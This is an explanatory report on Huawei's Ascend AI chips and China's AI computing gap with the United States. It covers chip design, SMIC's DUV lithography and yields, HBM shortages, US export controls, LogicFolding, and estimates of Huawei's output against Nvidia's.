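# Can Huawei's Ascend chips close China's AI computing gap?

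## The chips, the export controls and three meanings of "closing the gap"

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend family of AI processors. They are China's main domestic alternative to the chips of the American company Nvidia, whose best products the United States has kept from Chinese buyers, with some exceptions, since October 2022. Developers use such chips to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). Since the 910B and 910C appeared, people have disagreed about whether Ascend can take over this work inside China and whether China can make enough Ascend chips to approach American volumes. Supporters of export controls cite Huawei's difficulties as evidence that the controls work, while opponents argue from its progress that they backfire.

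Both sides speak of a compute gap, which can mean the difference in how much AI computing power Chinese and American chip suppliers produce, or in how much Chinese and American developers can use. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia narrows the gap between developers without changing the gap between suppliers.

### What an AI chip consists of

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished package that a customer buys. An AI chip's package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and the memory that supplies their data. In most AI chips this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The logic dies and HBM sit together on an interposer, a base of densely wired silicon, and thousands of short connections carry data between them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in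 AI, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres. To get more computing power than one die of that size can provide, a designer has to place several side by side. Nvidia does this in its Blackwell generation, which has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a number of nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, so the same area of silicon can do more arithmetic. Factories print the transistors with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a very short wavelength and can draw the finest features in fewer steps than deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which is older and coarser. China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, has to use DUV and print a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises its cost.

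Yield is the share of manufactured dies, or of finished packages, that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger. In the simplest model, if fatal defects land at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−AD). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, a die of 665 square millimetres works about 26 per cent of the time, and a die of 400 square millimetres about 45 per cent.

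Those two areas are the approximate die sizes of Huawei's last two generations. The Ascend 910B has one large logic die. The 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two such dies in one package, and many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, Huawei used two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield.

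The 950 comes in two versions that share the same logic and differ in memory. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved, so the 950PR can make do with 128 gigabytes of slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026, has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. That suits decode, the stage in which the model produces its answer piece by piece and must reread its weights (the numbers set in training) each time. If each piece requires reading 100 gigabytes, the 950DT needs at least 25 milliseconds per piece and the 950PR at least 62.5, however fast their logic dies are. Operators can spread that time across many users by serving them all with each read, but they cannot eliminate it.

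### The specifications and the H100-equivalent

AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's much newer Blackwell generation. The table gives peak speeds in petaflops (million billion arithmetic operations per second). Arithmetic that uses fewer bits is faster but less precise. The figures for the 950DT and the B300's speed and bandwidth come from Epoch AI's comparison, and the rest come from the makers' published specifications.

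| Chip | Peak arithmetic speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 petaflops (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop (8-bit); 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.989 petaflops (16-bit); 1.979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 petaflops (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

To add up different chips, analysts convert each one into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. The 950DT peaks at 1 petaflop at 8-bit precision and the H100 at 1.979, so one 950DT counts as about 0.5 of an H100.

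When two chips' best figures are at different precisions, the usual way to compare them is to multiply each chip's speed by the number of bits. US export rules use the same product, called total processing performance (TPP), with speed in trillions of operations per second. The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 910C has a TPP of 800 × 16, or 12,800, which is 0.8 times the H100's. The B300 has a TPP of 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, which is 3.4 times the H100's. The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C.

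The H100-equivalent does not account for memory, the links between chips, or how much of a chip's peak speed a program reaches, which depends heavily on software. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature and therefore expects Huawei's real performance to fall short of its H100-equivalents.

### The controls in order

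The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rule was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, as BIS restated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In practice it barred chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower links between chips, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those too. Since 17 November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even at a site abroad, as BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

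In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until then, Huawei could buy HBM abroad, while Chinese firms barely made any.

Washington then relaxed the controls for a while. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100 with faster memory. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

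All these rules covered the shipment of goods, not the rental of computing power. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that offering computing power over a network was not an export, so a data centre outside China could lawfully let Chinese customers use chips that they could not import. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, closes much of this route to the chips.

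News reports differ on which countries the rule covers. The Federal Register text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence if an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead placed the restricted data centres themselves in the embargoed countries. A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

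"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 750 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or some 220 B300s. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work across sites that share resources as one system. Operators that already supplied more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The rule is therefore not a ban, though it may work as one if BIS grants few licences.

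Chinese developers had come to depend on the rented chips. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Direct sales stopped in the same week. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January licensing policy still allowed such sales, so the decision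 was Nvidia's own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, had resigned five days before Kress's announcement and returned on 23 November. The Financial Times reported that after his return the company told manufacturers to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026).

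### Three questions under one phrase

"Closing the gap" can mean at least three things, and participants in the debate often offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

Whether an Ascend chip can replace an Nvidia chip for a given job in China depends on the job, the software and what else the buyer could get. For a Chinese company in December 2026, the alternative to an Ascend may be an older Nvidia chip, a smuggled one or no chip at all, but it is seldom a new B300. If a chatbot runs well on Ascend chips, that is good evidence that they can do that job, but it doesn't show how many chips the operator needed or whether anyone could train the next model on them.

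Whether Ascend matches Nvidia chip for chip depends on the measure. The B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's peak speed at 4-bit precision but only twice its memory bandwidth. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, though no authoritative price exists, and that a B300 costs about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A buyer able to get a 950DT might therefore find it a reasonable purchase for work that is mostly decode.

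Closing the gap can also mean matching the United States in total compute, which depends as much on the number of chips as on their quality. Ascend chips could run every chatbot in China competently even if Chinese factories produced only a small fraction of the American total. China could also, in principle, match that total with much weaker chips if it made enough of them. Most estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia alone, which is a convenient proxy for the two countries but omits other suppliers on both sides.

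### The two cases

The bottleneck case is that of Epoch AI and of Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The compute that a supplier produces is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips.
2. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and will stay so, because SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density without EUV, and Nvidia keeps improving too.
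3. Huawei's output is limited as well, by scarce HBM and by China's small capacity for advanced manufacturing.
4. The two shortfalls multiply. A supplier with half as many chips, each half as fast, has a quarter of the compute.
5. Therefore the gap in total compute will persist for as long as the controls hold back both factors.

McGuire stresses the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, while Epoch AI considers HBM the binding limit for now and expects the weakness of the chips themselves to matter more from about 2028. McGuire also concludes that the United States should keep its controls.

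Huawei's executives have put forward much of the catch-up case in their public roadmaps, including one from September 2025 and a keynote at an engineering conference, IEEE ISCAS, in 2026. Its premises are:

1. Customers need a system that finishes their work, and the speed of a single chip is only one part of that.
2. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about 310 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72 chips, which comes to about 245 if they are B300s.
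3. Faster links and better software will raise the share of peak speed that users obtain.
4. Export controls, along with Beijing's own refusal of some American chips, guarantee Huawei a large home market. Its sales there pay for more production, and its customers' engineers improve CANN by using it.
5. Therefore weaker chips need not keep China behind, and cutting off Nvidia's sales speeds the process up.

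Few people outside Huawei hold all five. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has rated the CloudMatrix highly as a system, but it also estimated, as McGuire reports, that a shortage of HBM would leave Huawei with far more dies than finished chips. That shortage is a premise of the bottleneck case. Nvidia, which has billions of dollars in sales at stake, bases its lobbying on guaranteed demand. Huang told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has since argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

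Epoch AI and Huawei agree that Huawei competes best with large connected systems and that its individual chips trail Nvidia's, but they disagree about supply. A CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, so relying on these systems works at national scale only if Huawei can get enough dies and memory to build the chips.

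## Evidence from factories and teardowns: lithography, yields and memory

Huawei can ship only as many Ascend chips as its scarcest component allows, and the evidence about the components is uneven. Analysts have cut open SMIC's chips and measured the transistors, so transistor density is well established. Most figures for SMIC's yields come from anonymous sources, and estimates of China's memory supply rely heavily on forecasts.

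### Printing 7 nm-class chips without EUV

A DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need lines at half that spacing or less. A node's name, such as 7 nm, no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, is in the 7 nm class. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. For the SemiAnalysis teardown *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner sliced through a Kirin 9030 and examined the slices under an electron microscope to work out how SMIC prints the chip.

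The transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, are about 32 nm apart. SMIC appears to start with an exposure that prints strips 128 nm apart. It coats the strips with a film, etches the film away everywhere except on their sides, and removes the strips. This leaves two thin walls for every strip, halving the spacing to 64 nm. Repeating the procedure on the walls halves it again to 32 nm. The result is only an even grid of lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut it into circuits, each aligned very precisely with the existing pattern. The lowest wiring layer, with lines 32.5 nm apart, also takes two rounds of halving. TSMC's N6, an older process of similar density, needs only one because its wiring is more widely spaced.

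Every extra step takes up machine time and adds another chance of ruining a die. The best estimate of the production time, from JPMorgan, is that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished chip, against about three on comparable TSMC processes. This evidence is weak because it comes second-hand from The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*, an article drafted with generative AI. A long cycle delays output more than it reduces it, but engineers also wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the finished chips.

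The result is a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured on N6. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area. SMIC's chips also use more power. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, though Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that difference to Huawei's core design.

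SMIC can still pack transistors more densely. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+5 about 164 million. However, more layers would need their line spacing halved twice, and N+5 would also have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC is advancing too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

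China could skip much of this work if it had its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese project had assembled a prototype using parts from older machines by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but 2030 seemed more realistic, according to TrendForce's summary (2025). Mirrors are one obstacle, since even ASML relies on a single supplier, Zeiss, for some of them. If such a mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be about as big as a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

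In the latest announcement, from October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype of only the light source for an EUV machine. It says that 90 per cent of the components are domestic and promises to commercialise the light source within three to five years. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the prototype's reported performance is far below what a factory needs, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had also announced an older type of machine, DUV, some years ago, and that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

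China's DUV effort has made more progress than that remark implies. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites a report in The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai has started to mass-produce advanced DUV machines, and that SMIC should receive some of the first in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast may still be right about scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, so SMIC will depend on imported machines for some time.

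### What the yield figures imply

Outsiders have to infer SMIC's defect density, the D in the random-defect model, Y = e^(−D × A). Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That gives D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a die of 800 square millimetres would have 2.1 defects on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−2.1), or about 12 per cent. The same density gives yields of 18 per cent for a 910C die and 35 per cent for a 950 die.

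The 70 per cent is an assumption, and there are few published figures to compare it with. In November 2024 a source told Reuters that SMIC's yield on the 910C was about 20 per cent. The report, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), put the yield on the older 910B at about 50 per cent and the threshold for commercial viability at more than 70. In February 2025 two people told the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40 per cent, up from 20 about a year earlier. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li) reported that Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent and that the production line had become profitable for the first time.

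A yield of 20 per cent on a 910C die implies about 72 per cent on the phone processor, very close to Epoch AI's assumption. The later figure of 40 per cent implies a much better process:

| Die area | Yield if 70% of phone dies work | Yield if 40% of 910C dies work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 83% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 58% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 40% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 33% |

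Neither column is safe to apply to the 950. The published figures are for N+2, SMIC's previous process, while the 950 uses N+3. TrendForce has described N+2 as still more stable than N+3, with a better yield. It is also unclear from the press reports whether the figures are for dies or finished packages. The 910B and 910C can use the same die, so the gap between 50 and 20 per cent in the Reuters report is odd if both figures refer to dies. One weakness of the model is that chipmakers can often sell a die with a faulty section switched off.

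Even so, smaller dies keep their advantage. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size or 143 of the 950's. At the yields in the middle column, SMIC would get 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies from each wafer. Each chip needs two dies, so a wafer would supply seven 910C chips or 25 of the 950. A 950 contains less silicon than a 910C, but SMIC would still get about twice as much working silicon from a wafer of 950 dies.

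### TSMC's dies in the 910C

Teardowns have undermined a common argument for SMIC's capacity, which assumes that SMIC makes the 910C and can therefore produce large AI dies in the hundreds of thousands that Huawei ships. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed a 910C, and by October it had concluded that TSMC made the dies in multiple samples. The memory was an older generation of HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

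US export controls barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei. Huawei got them in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded to the teardown by saying that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had since stopped.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies. By their count of 2025 shipments, the 910Cs shipped that year needed little more than half of those dies, even if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei could therefore have shipped them all without using any dies from SMIC.

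A teardown can establish where a die came from, because factories differ in the dimensions and structure of their transistors, but it cannot show how many other chips contain the same die. A few samples may even come from the same production batch. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC was also making Ascend dies in volume in 2025, enough for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of these chips would have to wait for memory. Given the teardown, 910C sales can't be used as evidence of SMIC's capacity, which remains uncertain. Sales of the 950 should be more informative, since Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

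### Why memory became the tighter limit

McGuire stresses chipmaking equipment, but Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC already has enough wafers for millions of Ascend dies and that Huawei lacks the memory to go with them. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and consider these figures conservative. In their baseline, Ascend gets at most 20,000 wafers a month. Even at the low yields in the table's middle column, that would supply the dies for about 1.7 million 910Cs a year, or 6 million 950s. Dies would be scarcer than memory only if SMIC's yields were far worse than anyone has reported.

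TrendForce named SMIC's limited advanced capacity as a possible obstacle for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, but Huawei could still get enough wafers if SMIC serves it first. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC. Beijing might have left out requests it considered hopeless, but the choice is consistent with a shortage of memory.

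Until 2025 Huawei relied on a stockpile of HBM. Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so the whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of it went to Huawei and estimates that enough remained for about 280,000 more 910Cs after production in 2024 and 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

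The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. CXMT makes ordinary memory in large volumes, but to make HBM it must also drill vertical connections through thinned dies and stack them accurately. Using SemiAnalysis's estimates, Epoch AI projects that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. About five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Accounting for this delay and for lower production earlier in the year cuts Epoch AI's estimate of the Ascends that Chinese HBM can support in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Huawei must also share this memory with Cambricon, Alibaba and others.

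CXMT could increase production faster than forecast. Patel and colleagues note that the company stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy advanced equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. In September 2025, they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount of HBM to China's supply. SemiAnalysis identified two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, that it says sent HBM to China attached to non-functional chips. It believes this route closed after it exposed it, since the companies' revenues returned to normal, but it does not rule out other routes. Epoch AI still includes smuggled memory in its 2026 estimate, enough for about 80,000 950DTs. It treats the distributors' revenue above a baseline as smuggling and converts it to memory at an assumed $15 per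 gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and the rise in revenue could have other causes.

Huawei has also designed a chip, the 950PR, that avoids HBM. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT could already make in quantity in early 2026. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei leaves prefill, which needs less bandwidth, to the 950PR and saves its HBM for the 950DT. CXMT's latest advance helps the 950PR most. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT began mass production on a new memory platform whose first products are LPDDR.

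In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged such memory unsuitable for leading models at scale. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. Huawei nevertheless planned for the 950PR to be about half of that year's production. HBM therefore limits the number of chips that are good at decode more tightly than it limits the total number of Ascends.

### LogicFolding

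In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two dies lie face to face, and copper pads on one join directly to copper pads on the other. These joints can be much denser than the solder bumps between the layers of an HBM stack, so a designer can split a single block of circuitry between the two dies. Signals that would have crossed the die sideways travel a short vertical distance instead, which saves time and power. Density also rises, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Most of the machines needed to bond the dies are not subject to US export controls.

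The Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in September 2026, is the first product to use the technique. Huawei says the processor's density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre and its fastest cores reach 3.1 GHz (TechNode, 2026). Huawei also claims to have cut power use by 66 per cent in the processor's AI unit, 58 per cent in its graphics unit and 41 per cent in its fastest cores (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

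Huawei's figure of 238 million can't be compared directly with the 224 million of TSMC's N3P, because Huawei counts differently. For its previous, single-layer generation, Huawei gives 155 million, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million. By their method, Huawei's stacked chips would reach only about 215 million by 2030.

Epoch AI found that Huawei's power figure for the fastest cores compares the new cores at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the old ones at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts, at what Huawei calls equal performance. Switching power rises in proportion to frequency and to the square of voltage, so those settings alone would account for a saving of about 39 per cent. If Huawei's comparison is fair, folding lets the cores run more slowly without losing performance, but they cannot achieve this saving while running at 3.1 GHz.

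Teardowns raise doubt about whether the Kirin 9050 Pro folds much logic at all. Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for the main logic and one for cache (memory built into the processor), according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, likewise described the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. AMD has sold processors with stacked cache for years. The Kirin is good evidence that Huawei can bond two active dies in a commercial product, but much weaker evidence that it can fold large blocks of logic, which an AI chip would need in order to gain much arithmetic speed.

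Larger dies also make stacking harder. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, a good die may land on a bad one, and the stack works only if both dies do. With the 70 per cent assumption, about half of phone-sized stacks would work, compared with 12 per cent for two dies of 400 square millimetres and less than 2 per cent for two of 800. Manufacturers can avoid most of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but they then have to place each die individually. Stacking also concentrates heat in a smaller area, and an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

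Huawei therefore intends to practise LogicFolding on several more generations of phone chips. The first Ascend to use it, the 990, is due in 2030, according to Epoch AI's account of the roadmap. That date could change. Huawei recently brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, though that chip does not use folding. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a TSMC process far denser than SMIC's.

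## Estimates of Chinese output against Nvidia's

The most detailed estimates of Huawei's output start with memory because it is the scarcest part of an Ascend chip. Analysts calculate how many chips the available memory can complete, convert that number to H100-equivalents, and do the same for Nvidia.

### Epoch AI's figures for 2026

Epoch AI counts each source of memory separately, because each suits a different chip. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of the 950PR, which needs no HBM. The old Samsung HBM fits only the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks enough is left for 430,000 of those, including 150,000 chips' worth that Huawei could save because it used smuggled memory in 2025. CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, can supply enough memory for 240,000 of the 950DT, in a version with 96 gigabytes instead of 144, and there is enough smuggled memory for another 80,000. The total is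 1.5 million chips.

A 950 of either kind counts as 0.505 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.81, so the conversion is:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.81 ≈ 540,000 + 350,000 = 890,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own median estimate is 880,000 chips. The 910Cs are less than a third of these but provide about two-fifths of the computing power. Once the foreign memory for the 910Cs runs out, Huawei will have to replace their computing power before its total output can grow.

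For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips, mostly B300s and Rubins, which come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, and 6 per cent at the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The gap of about 26 times has two factors:

- **Volume:** 5.9 million chips against 1.5 million, or 3.9 times as many.
- **Speed per chip:** an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents against 0.59, or 6.6 times as fast.

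To match Nvidia's 2026 output with 950DTs alone, Huawei would need 23 million / 0.505, or about 45 million chips. That is 30 times the number of chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects it to make. Wafer capacity would be an obstacle as well as memory. The lower of the two yield assumptions discussed earlier gives 25 chips per wafer, so SMIC would have to process about 150,000 wafers a month. Even the higher yield would require more than 90,000, while SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026 is about 60,000.

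The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This matches Epoch AI's total, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a reported Huawei plan.

### Other estimates

McGuire started from published production figures and doubled the highest to be generous to Huawei. Patel and colleagues forecast the number of Ascends from the supply of dies and memory, but didn't compare the result with Nvidia's output. The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast all the AI computing power that China would acquire in 2026, including imported and smuggled chips, measured in B300-equivalents.

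| Author | Date | Method | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chips that each source of memory can support | Half of the chips need no HBM, and foreign HBM supplements Chinese supply | 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Published unit counts and both companies' roadmaps | 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 | 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power |
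| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Supply of dies and HBM | No further foreign HBM | 805,000 Ascends in 2025; Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 |
| Grunewald | 2026 | Sum of imports, Chinese production and smuggling | Legally imported H200s make up about 60% | 320,000 B300-equivalents acquired in 2026 (90% interval: 150,000–600,000) |

Epoch AI and McGuire both estimate Huawei's 2026 output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because McGuire's figures are higher for both companies. He estimates that Huawei will make 2 million chips, half of them 910Cs. These equal about 1.3 million H100s, one and a half times Epoch AI's figure. He also assumes a higher output for Nvidia, 6.75 million chips. In his middle case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and its output is under 3 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 1 per cent in 2027.

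Most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and that of Patel and colleagues comes from the 950PR, whose memory Patel and colleagues had dismissed as too slow for leading models. Their estimates for Chinese HBM are close, but Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the United States would make 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling. Counting Nvidia's Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speed instead of their 8-bit speed raises the estimate from 21 to 49 times.

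Grunewald's assumption about H200s has not held up well. Sixty per cent of his total is 192,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 650,000 H200s if a B300 counts as 3.4 of them (his own conversion may differ). About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each before Nvidia stopped shipping. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

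The total may still fall within Grunewald's interval. He expected Ascends to contribute a quarter of it, or 80,000 B300-equivalents, but Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 260,000 B300-equivalents at the same conversion rate. If both estimates are taken at face value, Huawei has made up for most of the shortfall in H200s.

### Output from Chinese HBM alone

A second Epoch AI series estimates how much Huawei could produce if Chinese factories were its only source of HBM. In 2026, that is only the 240,000 950DTs, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Huawei's output rises to just under a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to almost 100 million, about 100 times as much.

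This series understates what Huawei can make from Chinese parts because it excludes the 950PR, whose memory probably also comes from CXMT. Adding 750,000 of these chips brings the 2026 figure to about half a million H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

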